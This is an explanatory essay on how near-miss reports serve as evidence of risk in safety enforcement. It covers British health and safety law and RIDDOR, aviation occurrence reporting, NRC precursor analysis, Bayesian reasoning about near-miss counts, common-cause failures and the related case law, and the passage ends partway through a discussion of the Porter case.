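# Near Misses and AI Incident Reports as Evidence of Risk in Safety Enforcement

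## What near misses are, who must report them and why enforcers want them

A near miss is an event that caused no harm but could have done so if circumstances had been slightly different. Safety laws in many industries require companies to report certain near misses to a regulator. The regulator studies the reports to learn how accidents begin, and sometimes uses them to prove that a company was running a dangerous operation even though nobody had yet been harmed. When nobody has been injured, a prosecutor needs other evidence of danger, and the company's own report is an obvious source. Factories, mines and airlines have had to file such reports for decades. Lawmakers have recently begun to impose similar duties on developers of artificial intelligence (AI), whose systems can also fail in alarming ways without hurting anyone.

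Suppose a steel pin snaps in the jib of a tower crane early one Sunday, and the jib falls across the builder's yard below. The yard is locked and empty, so nobody is hurt, and the only losses are the crane and a length of fence. What does the collapse prove about the risk the crane posed?

When a crane collapses in an empty yard on a Sunday, the collapse proves that the crane could fall. What it shows about the danger to people depends on why the yard was empty. It may have been empty only because it was Sunday, and on Monday a dozen people would have been working under the jib. Or the owner may have seen a forecast of high winds and sent everyone home. The wreckage alone doesn't show whether luck or a precaution kept people safe.

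Safety specialists call something with the potential to cause harm a hazard, and the crane was one from the day the builders put it up. Risk combines the chance that a hazard causes harm with how severe the harm would be, so the same crane poses a larger risk over a busy yard than over a deserted one. A barrier is any technical or human safeguard between a hazard and harm, such as the locked gate, the wind forecast or the inspection that should have found the cracked pin. The collapse was a near miss, but it would have been an accident if the jib had landed on someone. It was probably also a precursor, meaning an event that completes part of a sequence that would end in an accident.

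Regulators want to hear about such events partly because deaths are too rare to learn from and come too late. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, reports in its *Consultation on proposals for The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences* (2026) that 124 workers died in accidents at work in 2024/25 across all industries. An inspector who waited for deaths before forming a view about tower cranes would have very few cases to go on, and each would be a death the inspector was supposed to prevent.

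### The duty not to expose people to risk

If HSE wanted to prosecute the crane's owner, it would use the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 2 requires employers to keep their employees safe and healthy at work, and to look after their welfare, so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 requires an employer to run its business so that, again so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose anyone else, such as visitors, contractors or passers-by, to risks to their health or safety. Failing in either duty is an offence under section 33, even if no accident happens.

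The duties are not absolute, because they apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable". SDS Manager's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act (HSWA) 1974 Overview*, a software vendor's guide for employers, describes this as a comparison between how large a risk is and how much time, money and effort an employer would need to control it. An employer must be ready to spend considerable sums on a high risk, but may decline a disproportionate precaution against a trivial one. The employer has to make this judgement in advance. The crane's owner therefore cannot plead that the collapse turned out to be harmless, but a court should not condemn the owner merely because, with hindsight, one more inspection would have found the crack. Once the prosecution has shown a risk of injury, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more, as the House of Lords held in *R v Chargot (trading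 as Contract Services) and others* (2008).

The meaning of "risk" was open to argument until a case about the air conditioning at the Science Museum in London. In 1989 Richard Luce, then Minister for the Arts, told Parliament that the museum faced a charge under the Act after an inspection of its water cooling plant (Hansard, 1989). Two cooling towers on one of its buildings contained the bacterium that causes legionnaires' disease, a severe form of pneumonia, but nobody had caught the disease. The museum's lawyers argued that the prosecution had not shown any actual risk to the public, and that without one there was no offence.

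The Court of Appeal rejected the argument on 9 March 1993. Lord Justice Steyn held that in ordinary English the word "risks" conveys the possibility of danger, which the prosecution had shown. The Act also gives inspectors their powers to enter premises, order improvements and stop dangerous work, and he reasoned that the museum's reading, which required "actual danger", would make those powers harder to use when they are most useful. XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger* quotes the judgment's description of this result as a "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the statute.

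A possibility of danger is easy to show, because almost anything might hurt someone, so later courts have had to limit the test. HSE's *Evidential stage*, part of the regulator's guide for its enforcement staff, tells the official who approves a prosecution to consider whether there was a material risk, as opposed to a trivial or fanciful one, and whether some danger was foreseeable. The prosecution need not prove that anyone could have foreseen the accident itself. In *R v Porter* (2008) the Court of Appeal quashed a headmaster's conviction over the death of a three-year-old boy, who had jumped from some playground steps, injured his head and caught an infection in hospital. Steps are an everyday risk, so the boy's death did not establish an offence. The Act is concerned with exposure to risk rather than harm, which is why there was an offence in the museum's case even though everyone had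 stayed well.

At the Science Museum, an inspector came across a dangerous condition without any near miss having occurred. In the crane example, too, the better charge concerns the condition itself. For weeks before the collapse, people worked six days out of seven beneath a jib that hung from a cracked pin. A charge based on the moment of collapse would be weaker because the yard was empty, and the owner might argue with some justification that the falling jib exposed nobody to danger. The collapse is still useful to the inspector because it reveals the earlier danger.

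### Which near misses employers in Great Britain must report

The inspector relies on somebody telling HSE about a near miss. The *Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013* (RIDDOR) are meant to make sure that somebody does. Under regulation 7, the responsible person, usually the employer or whoever was in control of the premises, must report any "dangerous occurrence". They must notify the authorities without delay, by the quickest practicable means, and in most cases send a report within 10 days. Failing to do this is an offence under the 1974 Act, but it is a defence to prove that the defendant did not know of the event and had taken all reasonable steps to be told.

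A near miss is a dangerous occurrence only if it arises out of or in connection with work and belongs to a class of event in Schedule 2, a list of 87 paragraphs that covers ordinary workplaces, mines, quarries, railways and offshore installations. If a ladder slips and the window cleaner saves himself by grabbing the gutter, that is a near miss, but his employer does not have to report it. HSE wrote the list, and the minister who signed the regulations adopted its proposals unchanged.

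The drafters used different tests of danger in different paragraphs. Paragraph 1 covers the collapse, overturning or failure of any load-bearing part of lifting equipment. It contains no condition about people, so a crane's owner must report a collapse even if nobody was nearby, whether by luck or by planning. The same goes for the collapse of a substantial part of a scaffold more than five metres high, for a vehicle that touches an uninsulated overhead line of more than 200 volts, and for the sudden, uncontrolled release of half a tonne of flammable gas in the open air. The drafters had already judged these events dangerous, so the reporter only has to recognise that one has happened.

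Other paragraphs use the word "could", which leaves part of the judgement to the reporter. The failure of a pressure vessel is reportable if it "could cause the death of any person". A collision between trains on a factory or dock site is reportable if it could have caused a death or one of the serious injuries that RIDDOR specifies. The rule for biological agents adds another hypothetical step, because a laboratory must report an incident that could have resulted in the escape of an agent likely to cause severe illness, even if nothing escaped and nobody was there to fall ill. When breathing apparatus malfunctions while its wearer is testing it just before use, the employer must report it if the same malfunction during use would have put the wearer at significant risk.

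*Dangerous occurrences*, HSE's guidance on the list, plays down the difficulty of deciding what could have happened. It says reporting "does not require complex analysis" and is more a matter of reasonable judgement about whether the incident caused a real risk of harm. HSE explains that it wants reports quickly and does not want to lose the information. It does not want site managers to estimate a probability. Some of its examples help them judge the risk. After a pressure vessel bursts, the manager should ask whether flying debris hit anyone or could have. After a harmful substance escapes, the manager should consider what it was, how much escaped, where it went and whether people could foreseeably have been in its way.

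The drafters were least consistent about whether an incident must be reported when a safeguard works. An unintended explosion at an explosives factory is normally reportable, but not if a fail-safe device or a safe system of work prevented it from endangering anyone, apparently because there was then no danger to report. The rule for oil and gas wells is the opposite. If normal control of a well fails and the blow-out preventer, a large valve assembly that seals the well in an emergency, comes into operation, the operator must report it even though the barrier held, because HSE wants to know that it was needed.

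Both choices are defensible. A factory that handles explosives expects an occasional ignition and designs its buildings to withstand it, whereas a well that has come to depend on its blow-out preventer has usually lost its earlier protections. But the rules treat near misses as evidence of different things. The explosives rule is concerned with whether people were in danger, and the well rule with how many safeguards were left. Neither rule covers the crane's owner, whether or not everyone had been sent home.

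### What HSE does with a report

HSE's *Report of a Dangerous Occurrence* is a short form on which the employer states where the event took place, what kind of work was going on and which type of occurrence it was. It also has a box for further information, with prompts for the events that led to the occurrence, the part that people played, and any action the company has taken to prevent a repetition. These answers are worth a prosecutor's attention because an employer who answers fully will have described the cause, named the human errors and listed the precautions it had not taken before.

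HSE assesses each report for risk and for what regulatory action might achieve, then passes it to the right enforcing authority, which may be HSE itself, a local council, the rail regulator or the nuclear regulator. Inspectors can respond with anything from advice to a formal enforcement notice, and can start or recommend a prosecution where they think the circumstances warrant punishment. HSE also combines the reports with other data to look for growing risks. At mines and quarries, the law also protects evidence by barring anyone from disturbing the place where a dangerous occurrence happened for three clear days after the notification, unless an inspector visits sooner or safety requires it.

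In this sequence, HSE uses the same reports for learning and for enforcement. *Smith v Gatwick Airport Ltd* (2003), a High Court case, concerned a council inspector's prosecution of the airport after a passenger on an airport buggy badly injured her finger on a door. The judge quoted the airport's own report to the enforcing authority as part of the evidence. That report was a single sentence about an injury, so it did the company little damage, but a candid account of a near miss could do more.

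HSE is not satisfied with the current list. In April 2026 it opened a consultation on changes to RIDDOR, and its main example on dangerous occurrences came from a British tunnelling project. Workers were maintaining a boring machine's cutting head underground, in a small chamber of compressed air, when water burst in. They escaped by emergency decompression, which is itself dangerous. Nobody had to report the incident, because the list covers inrushes of water in mines but not in tunnels.

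The proposals would add to the list of reportable incidents those involving tunnelling, falling objects on construction and demolition sites, overturned construction plant, and hoses or pipes that whip loose under pressure. They would also extend existing entries to cover geothermal wells and offshore wind farms. HSE estimated that the changes would produce about 890 extra reports a year, half of them about falling objects. The total cost would be about £27,000, or roughly £30 a report.

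Two of the smaller changes show how hard it is to write such a list. The present diving rule makes a failure of life-support equipment reportable only if it "causes a significant risk of personal injury to a diver". HSE wants to delete those words, which it calls highly subjective and says companies often use to avoid reporting. For falling objects, it wants to add a condition, that the object could have killed someone, because otherwise it would receive too many reports of trivial incidents such as dropped spanners. For each entry, HSE has chosen which problem it minds less, giving reluctant companies a way to avoid reporting or receiving many reports that nobody needs to read, and it is hard to see what else it could do.

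The Chartered Institute of Environmental Health, the professional body for many of the council officers who enforce the Act, replied that the list should also include overturned agricultural machinery because farming has so many serious incidents. The consultation closed on 7 July 2026. HSE promised to publish a summary of its response, but its consultation page still showed no outcome in late August. Any change to the list will need new regulations, and the 2013 version applies until ministers make them.

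### How aviation does it

RIDDOR excludes some events in industries that have their own reporting systems, including accidents and serious incidents to aircraft, which aviation rules already require people to notify. Europe's main aviation reporting law is Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, and Britain kept a version of it after leaving the European Union. The regulation covers "occurrences", meaning any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft, its occupants or anyone else, or that could endanger them if not corrected. This includes crashes, near misses and many lesser events, such as a maintenance error that an engineer discovers before take-off. RIDDOR lists in advance the workplace events that matter, whereas the aviation law starts with a wide definition and leaves the sorting until later.

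Reports are either mandatory or voluntary. Mandatory reports cover a list of events, set out in a separate EU regulation, that pose a significant risk to safety. Pilots, maintenance engineers, air traffic controllers and certain others must report these events within 72 hours, and their employers then have a further 72 hours to inform the national authority. The duty therefore falls on individuals as well as companies, unlike the duty to report crane incidents. As with blow-out preventers, an event may have to be reported even when the safeguard worked. If the collision-avoidance system orders a crew to climb or descend, the crew must report it even if the aircraft then passed each other safely. Voluntary reports cover anything else that someone in the industry regards as an actual or potential hazard. People will make them only if they trust what happens next, so the regulation also limits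 what employers and authorities may do with a report.

The other large difference is that aviation authorities grade each event. Under a common European scheme, they use two scales. One is the severity of the accident that could have resulted, which depends largely on how many people might have died. The other is how close the event came to that accident, which assessors judge by which barriers failed, which one stopped the sequence, and how many remained. An airliner that strays onto an active runway and stops because a controller noticed will score differently from one that stops because the other pilot happened to look up.

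An assessor who applied this method to the crane would have to determine whether the yard was empty by luck or by design, which paragraph 1 of Schedule 2 does not address. The grade would still depend on expert judgement, but the assessor would be judging this particular collapse, whereas a place on a list reflects a judgement about collapses in general.

### What a place on the list proves

A prosecutor who shows that the crane's owner had to report the collapse has some evidence of risk, though not much. HSE and the minister decided that failures of lifting equipment, as a class, were dangerous enough for the regulator to hear of every case. HSE describes the events on its list as having "a high potential to cause death or serious injury". An owner who told the court that a falling jib is a minor matter would find that description hard to overcome.

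The listing does not show that this particular jib nearly hit anyone, because the owner would have had to report it even if nobody had been nearby. A report under one of the "could have" paragraphs is stronger evidence of risk. A company that reports a collision between trains on its site has had to decide that the collision could have killed or seriously injured someone, and it knows the site better than the prosecutor does. But the company made that decision within days, on HSE's advice not to analyse too much, and could have been prosecuted for not reporting, so a cautious manager reports whenever in doubt.

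The listing also does not show that the owner broke the law, because owners must report the event whatever caused it. An owner who inspected the crane on schedule but could not reasonably have found the flaw in the pin must send in the same form as an owner who had not looked at the pin in years. The inspector needs the maintenance records and the pin itself to tell the two cases apart.

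## What one near miss shows about the probability of harm

HSE's list is evidence that a kind of event is dangerous. To find out how close a particular event came to hurting somebody, an investigator has to explain why nobody was hurt. Usually, as with the crane, either the barriers failed and the people nearby were lucky, or the barriers worked. If they failed, the event differs from an accident only in its outcome. If they worked, the company can fairly cite the event as evidence that its precautions are sound.

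### Telling a working barrier from luck

An investigator can usually choose between the two explanations by asking, as aviation assessors do, which barriers failed and which held, and whether those that held were meant to prevent such an accident. Two fires at American nuclear power plants show how much the answers matter.

In March 1975 an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks around a seal, and the flame set fire to electrical cables. Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems. Operators kept the reactor cool by working relief valves remotely and running pumps meant for other purposes, including those of the control rod system. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists the fire among the most serious near misses in its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). NRC analysts estimated that, once the fire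 had happened, the chance of damage to the reactor core was 0.4.

In March 2024 a transformer failed and burned at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. The reactor shut down automatically, an emergency diesel generator supplied the safety equipment that had lost its normal power, and the plant's fire brigade put the fire out in 41 minutes. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the chance of core damage was about six in a million.

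Both cores survived. At Waterford this was because the emergency equipment worked, but Browns Ferry had lost its emergency equipment, and the staff managed with what was left. A manager at either plant could truthfully have reported that the core stayed cool.

An investigator can sometimes estimate how lucky an outcome was. If the crane was equally likely to fall on any day of the week, it had one chance in seven of falling on an empty yard. NRC analysts made a similar estimate for a 1979 event at the St. Lucie nuclear plant in Florida. During Hurricane David, a cable fell across the lines to a transformer, and a backup generator then failed to start. The reactor was already shut down, which made the loss of power less dangerous. The analysts still counted the event, assuming a probability of 0.75 that it could have happened with the reactor running. If the operators had shut the reactor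 down because of the hurricane, they would have deserved more credit, like the crane owner who read the forecast.

### Why near misses reassure people

People who have been through a near miss tend to choose the comfortable explanation. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, management researchers at Georgetown University, tested this in several experiments. In one, reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager was short of time and had skipped both an investigation of a possible design flaw and a review by colleagues.

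Every participant read about the same decisions, with one of three endings. In the success, the spacecraft worked. In the near miss, the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the sun happened to be in a position that let the spacecraft keep sending data. In the failure, the sun was in the wrong position and the mission was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and markedly lower after the failure, even though the near miss and the failure differed only because of the sun's position, which the manager could not control.

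In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley had students operate a simulated Mars rover and decide each day whether to drive or stay put. The forecast gave a 95% chance of a severe dust storm, and a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Half the students also learned that the rover had driven through earlier storms undamaged. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen reported in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), an article for managers, that about three quarters of this group drove on, compared with 13% of the students who knew nothing about earlier storms.

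Both groups put the risk of wheel failure at 40%, but the participants who knew of the rover's earlier escapes were more comfortable with that risk. A sensible operator could have lowered the estimate a little and defended driving on that basis, because a rover that has come through several storms may have tougher wheels than the forecast assumed. With a 40% risk of failure in each storm, a rover would survive three storms only about 22% of the time.

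The effect extends beyond students playing games. *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) describes work by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin on floods and hurricanes, in which both professional risk experts and the general public took fewer precautions against the next disaster after a near miss. This finding is somewhat at odds with *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from the industrial hygiene association AIHA, which describes safety professionals as nearly alone in routinely treating near misses as warnings.

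The finding has limits. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, Schneier (2015) quotes the summary of a later paper by the same researchers, which links the false reassurance to near misses that people interpret as disasters that did not occur. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls these "resilient" near misses and contrasts them with "vulnerable" ones, in which people notice how the event almost caused harm and take more care afterwards. She also cites Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of two hurricanes in 1996, which looked for a "cry wolf" effect among South Carolinians whom the earlier storm had missed and did not find one.

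An inspector or a judge who hears that a collapse injured nobody may well make the same mistake as the people who rated the spacecraft's manager. Dillon's work also suggests that lawyers could exploit this. If the description of an event changes how dangerous it feels, a prosecutor can make a dropped spanner sound like a narrow escape, and a defence lawyer can present a real narrow escape as a successful test. Both have less room to do this when the event is described in numbers.

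### What a count of near misses proves

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose that crane companies with adequate safety systems have a near miss in 0.1% of lifts, and those with deficient systems have one in 2% of lifts. An inspector knows from past visits that about 10% of companies have deficient systems. One company then reports a single near miss in 100 lifts.

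Suppose 1,000 such companies, 900 adequate and 100 deficient, each make 100 lifts. The chance that an adequate company has exactly one near miss is 100 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹, or about 9%, so about 82 of the adequate companies will report one. For a deficient company the chance is 100 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹⁹, or about 27%, so about 27 of those will. Of the 109 companies that report one near miss, 27 are deficient, so the report raises the probability that a company is deficient from 10% to about 25%. That is a good reason to visit, although the company is still more likely to be adequate.

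About 18 of the deficient companies will have three near misses in 100 lifts, and most likely none of the adequate ones will, so a company with three has about a 99% probability of having a deficient system. The probability rises so sharply because each near miss multiplies the odds of deficiency by 20, while each uneventful lift reduces them by only about 2%.

Those small reductions add up, however. A company that reports one near miss in 10,000 lifts has given the inspector strong evidence that its system is adequate, because a deficient system would have produced about 200. On these figures, one near miss counts against the company if it has made fewer than about 157 lifts, and in its favour if it has made more.

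| Lifts | Near misses | Probability that the system is deficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% |
| 100 | 0 | 2% |
| 100 | 1 | 25% |
| 100 | 2 | 87% |
| 100 | 3 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1 | practically zero |

A near-miss report is therefore hard to interpret without the total number of operations. The form that employers send to HSE describes the event, so the inspector has to get the number of lifts from somewhere else.

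The last row of the table should also make an inspector suspicious. Even an adequate company should have about ten near misses in 10,000 lifts, and the chance of it having one or none is about one in 2,000. The company may be much better than adequate, but it is at least as likely that its crane drivers have stopped reporting near misses, in which case the missing reports make the company look safer in the calculation.

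The answer also depends heavily on what the inspector believed beforehand. If only 1% of companies are deficient, one near miss in 100 lifts raises the probability that this company is deficient to 3%, and three raise it to 93%. If half of companies are deficient, a single near miss raises it to 75%. The inspector also needs a source for the two near-miss rates, such as the records of similar cranes or deliberate tests, and a new kind of machine may have no records. The arithmetic assumes that each lift is an independent trial, so three alarms in one week from the same cracked pin should count as closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

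### How the NRC measures a near miss

A count of near misses gives the same weight to a hook that swung a little wide as to a jib that a safety cable caught a metre above someone's head. Precursor analysis instead takes a single event and estimates how likely it was to become an accident.

The NRC set up its precursor programme after two groups of reviewers asked for something like it. In 1978 a committee reviewing the NRC's main study of reactor risk recommended that analysts treat precursors the same way as hypothetical accidents. The following year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered core damage, and the inquiry concluded that somebody must systematically evaluate operating experience across the industry.

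Plant operators have to report certain events to the NRC. Idaho National Laboratory screens the reports for the NRC and discards about 85% of them. An analyst examines the rest, using a computer model of the plant when a simple calculation isn't enough. The model contains the sequences of failures that could end in core damage, with a probability for each failure. The analyst sets whatever failed in the real event to "failed" and recalculates the probability of core damage. The operator then has 30 days to comment on any event the analyst classes as a precursor.

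The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) explains that analysts take the observed failures as given but assume that everything else could have failed with its usual probability, including equipment that worked perfectly during the event. If they also took the successes as given, any event that stopped short of core damage would have a risk of zero, and the analysis would be pointless.

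Consider a better crane, with a safety cable meant to hold the jib if the pin snaps and an alarm meant to clear the yard if the cable also fails. Suppose the cable fails one time in 10 and the alarm fails to clear the yard one time in five. The pin snaps, the cable holds, and nobody is harmed. The analyst takes the snapped pin as given, however rare such a failure may be, and ignores the fact that the cable held this time. The chance that the jib would have fallen on an occupied yard is therefore 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or one in 50.

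Whether one in 50 is a high probability depends on the threshold. The NRC generally calls an event a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor, which it must report to Congress, if the probability is at least one in a thousand. It sets a higher threshold for some events in which the reactor shuts down, so that the programme is not overloaded with routine shutdowns. The Waterford fire, at six in a million, did not count as a precursor because the threshold for that plant was 18 in a million. A crane regulator would have to choose its own threshold, since a falling jib can kill a few people whereas a damaged core can endanger a district. If it chose one in a thousand, the probability of harm from the snapped pin would be 20 times the threshold.

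If one near miss in 50 would otherwise have ended in injury, then on the inspector's earlier figures an adequate company injures someone about once in 50,000 lifts and a deficient one about once in 2,500. Before any report arrives, the inspector's estimate for a company of unknown quality is one injury in about 17,000 lifts. After one near miss in 100 lifts, it is one in about 8,700. The near miss roughly doubles the estimated risk, which is a smaller increase than people would expect from a photograph of a dangling jib.

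Most precursors look undramatic. The NRC found nine among the 165 reports that operators filed in 2024, and it added a tenth from an inspection finding that the operator had not reported. Most of the ten involved equipment that would not have worked if needed, usually a backup diesel generator. At the FitzPatrick plant in New York, an oil leak had left a generator unable to do its job for 195 days.

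For faults like these, the NRC calculates how much the fault added to the probability of core damage over the whole time it lasted, so the result depends heavily on duration. In May 2024 an operator at Watts Bar in Tennessee closed the wrong valve while the duplicate cooling system was out for maintenance, which left the plant with neither system. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and the NRC rated the mistake as having very low safety significance.

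NRC inspectors use the same models in enforcement. When they find that an operator's poor performance caused a fault, they grade the fault by the probability it added: green for less than one in a million, then white and yellow, and red for one in 10,000 or more. The precursor programme also covers events for which nobody was to blame. A generator failure at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 2023 shows why risk needs to be assessed separately from blame. The NRC at first treated the failure as the result of poor performance. It withdrew that view after reviewing the operator's evidence, leaving only a minor maintenance violation that it could not directly link to the failure. Its analysts still calculated added risks of ten in a million for one reactor and five in a million for the other, both high enough to count as precursors.

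### When barriers fail together

Multiplying 0.1 by 0.2 is correct only if the cable and the alarm fail independently. Suppose the same contractor maintains both and has not visited for two years. If the cable has rusted through, the alarm's battery is probably dead too. If the alarm fails 80% of the time when the cable has failed, the chance of the jib falling on an occupied yard is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, four times the earlier answer. The alarm may still fail only 20% of the time overall, so an inspector who checked each barrier's record separately would not notice that the two tend to fail together.

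Several of the worst precursors in the NRC's list are of this kind. In 1983 both of the breakers that should have shut down the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey failed to open because the same latch mechanism had jammed in each, and staff had to shut the reactor down by hand. The same thing happened three days later. The Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin had several emergency feedwater pumps so that one failure would not matter, but in 1975 resin beads from the water treatment equipment clogged the strainers of all of them.

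To allow for this, the NRC uses past events to estimate how often a failure disables more than one component. For two generators, let Q be the probability that a given one fails, α₂ the fraction of failure events that involve both, and α₁ the fraction that involve only one. Once one generator has failed, the probability that the other fails too is α₁Q + α₂. If each generator fails one time in 100 and 5% of failure events involve both, this probability is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05, or about 6%, compared with 1% if the generators failed independently.

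One of the NRC's own examples helps explain why plant operators often dispute the adjustment. A diesel generator failed its monthly test because painters had painted over moving parts of its fuel system. Nobody had recently painted the other generator. The operator could argue that the failure was a one-off, since wet paint on one machine cannot stop another. The NRC identified the underlying fault as a failure to check that equipment still worked after maintenance. The rule about checking applied to both generators, and the other one had avoided the problem only because of the maintenance schedule.

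I find the NRC's answer convincing as far as it goes, but

 it depends on how broadly an inspector describes the fault. NRC guidance prefers "inadequate test control" to a description that mentions the particular bearings somebody failed to test, because a narrow description hides the wider weakness. But a broad enough description will connect almost any two machines in a plant. The NRC also gives no credit when the operator tests the other generator and finds it sound, and it concedes that its figures, which pool failures from many causes, may be too high or too low for the case in hand. These are reasonable shortcuts for a regulator comparing hundreds of events. A prosecutor who borrowed the method would need evidence that the shared weakness existed, such as maintenance records with no checks in them for either generator.

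### Whether minor events predict severe ones

If near misses and deaths came in a fixed ratio, investigators could skip most of this work and count near misses. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed such a ratio in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 would cause no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a major injury. Safety managers have drawn these figures as a triangle ever since, and many concluded that reducing the small events at the base would reduce the deaths at the top in proportion.

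Heinrich's ratio has not held up well. Nobody has been able to check his original records, and when Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies in 1969, he found 600 harmless incidents for every serious injury. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, found that in Finnish construction there tended to be fewer deaths when more accidents were recorded. Better reporting might explain some of that, since a company that records every minor injury may also take more care with scaffolding.

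Wright and van der Schaaf (2004), in *Accident versus Near Miss Causation*, pointed out that critics often confuse the ratio with the separate claim that minor and severe events have the same causes. They tested this claim about causes on British railway incidents, comparing near misses with events that caused damage and events that caused injury or death. Only three of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency across the groups. This is decent support for studying near misses, at least within one industry and among events serious enough for someone to investigate.

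The largest test of Heinrich's triangle gives it some support. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed more than 25,000 American mining establishments over 13 years. Those with more of the less severe incidents were more likely to have a death, though the link was weaker for milder incidents. Whether the results formed a triangle depended on how the researchers graded severity. An inspector can therefore treat a poor record of minor incidents as some evidence of danger at a mine, but can't assume that 300 near misses correspond to one death.

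The triangle is most misleading when the minor events and the disaster have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker found in 2007 that BP had taken falling personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Those rates mostly reflect slips, falls and strained backs, which a refinery can reduce without improving the equipment that keeps flammable liquid inside a tower.

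Disasters also make their precursors look more predictive than they were. Tinsley observes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses, and the National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) suggests that probably every serious event had a precursor. Both claims can be true even if hardly any precursors lead to disasters. An investigator who works backwards from an explosion will find the warnings that preceded it, but not the thousands of similar warnings at plants that never exploded.

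A simple count of events can mislead badly even when every event is serious. The NRC identified 74 precursors at American reactors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them, both losses of the outside power supply, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. In the crane yard, likewise, a long list of dropped spanners is weak evidence that a jib will fall, but one cracked pin on another crane of the same model is a reason to stop work and inspect the crane.

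## How a near miss is used to prove a breach in court

Suppose HSE prosecutes the crane's owner for the weeks before the collapse, when people worked beneath a jib that hung from a cracked pin. To meet the criminal standard of proof, the prosecutor must make the jurors sure that the owner's business exposed people to a real risk. If they are sure, they must convict unless the owner proves that it did everything reasonably practicable to keep people safe. The owner only has to prove this on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not.

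In *C-T Aviation Solutions Ltd v Regina (Health and Safety Executive)* (2015), the Court of Appeal said that a prosecutor under section 3 must prove that there was a material risk, that it affected people the defendant did not employ, and that it arose from the defendant's business. HSE had prosecuted the company that designed a pedestrian crossing at Luton Airport after a lorry killed Mary Whiting there. HSE did not have to prove that the design caused her death, but it could use her death as evidence of what might happen at the crossing. When nobody has been hurt, the prosecutor needs other evidence of the risk.

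### What an injury proves

*Chargot* is the leading case on what prosecutors must prove. In 2003 a dumper truck tipped over on a construction site and buried its driver, Shaun Riley, under its load of soil. According to *R v Chargot*, by the law firm CMS, nobody saw the accident and investigators never established exactly why the truck tipped, but they found that Riley had not been wearing a seat belt and that the project had no training, safety helmets or risk assessments. A jury convicted two companies and a director, who had to pay a £75,000 fine and £100,000 in costs.

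The defendants argued that the prosecution had to identify and prove the particular acts or omissions that broke the law. The House of Lords disagreed. Lord Hope, whom the Court of Appeal quoted at length in *EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009), reasoned that sections 2 and 3 require a result, which is that people are kept safe, and let the employer decide how to achieve it. The prosecutor therefore has to prove only that the employer did not achieve that result. When a worker is injured, he said, "the facts will speak for themselves", because there would have been no accident if the employer had kept the worker safe.

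Lord Hope added that a case in which the alleged risk has injured nobody "cannot be dealt with so easily". The prosecutor must then identify the particular risk and prove how the employer breached its duty, which is much of the detail that the defendants in *Chargot* had demanded. Asserting only that the workplace was dangerous is unlikely to be enough. In a case against the crane's owner, HSE would probably call an engineer to explain how the crack grew and when an inspection would have revealed it, and would use the site's rota to show who had been working under the jib.

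In *EGS*, a nine-year-old boy visiting his grandparents reached through a 160 mm gap beside some electric gates and pressed the exit button on the back of the pillar. The opening gate crushed him. The trial judge stopped the section 3 case against the company that had fitted the gates' electrical parts because he thought the company could not have foreseen the risk. A manager at a large supplier had also told the judge that installers commonly put the button there.

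The Court of Appeal ordered the trial to resume. A child had been able to reach the button and had died as a result, and that alone was enough to put the case to a jury. The jury could still find the company not guilty if it decided that the risk was trivial or accepted that the company had done all it reasonably could.

In 2011 the Court of Appeal heard two appeals together, one by the sweet maker Tangerine Confectionery and the other by the waste company Veolia. The In-House Lawyer's *The future is bright, the future is Tangerine* describes Lord Justice Hughes's conclusion that an injury is only evidence of a risk. This corrected the view, which a prosecutor might have taken from *Chargot* and *EGS*, that every accident proves a risk. Lord Justice Hughes also held that it matters whether some danger was foreseeable.

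In *Controlled risks*, Michael Veal, a solicitor whose firm acted in the appeals, calls the cause of the accident "a side show". This helps a prosecutor who has no accident to rely on, because a near miss can be evidence of a risk, as an injury can. A near miss is usually weaker evidence, because something more would have had to go wrong for anyone to be hurt, and the prosecutor has to prove that this could have happened.

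### Telling a real risk from a fanciful one

In *Porter*, the case of the boy who jumped from the playground steps, the Court of Appeal had already considered how to recognise a real risk. According to the case summary *Regina v Porter*, Lord Justice Moses said that no single test would work for every case but that certain factors would usually matter. He gave weight to the absence of earlier accidents, because children had used those steps, or jumped from them, countless times under the same level of supervision. Nobody had suggested a better way to build the steps. The playground had plenty of other places to jump from, and none of them had drawn concern from a governor, parent or teacher.

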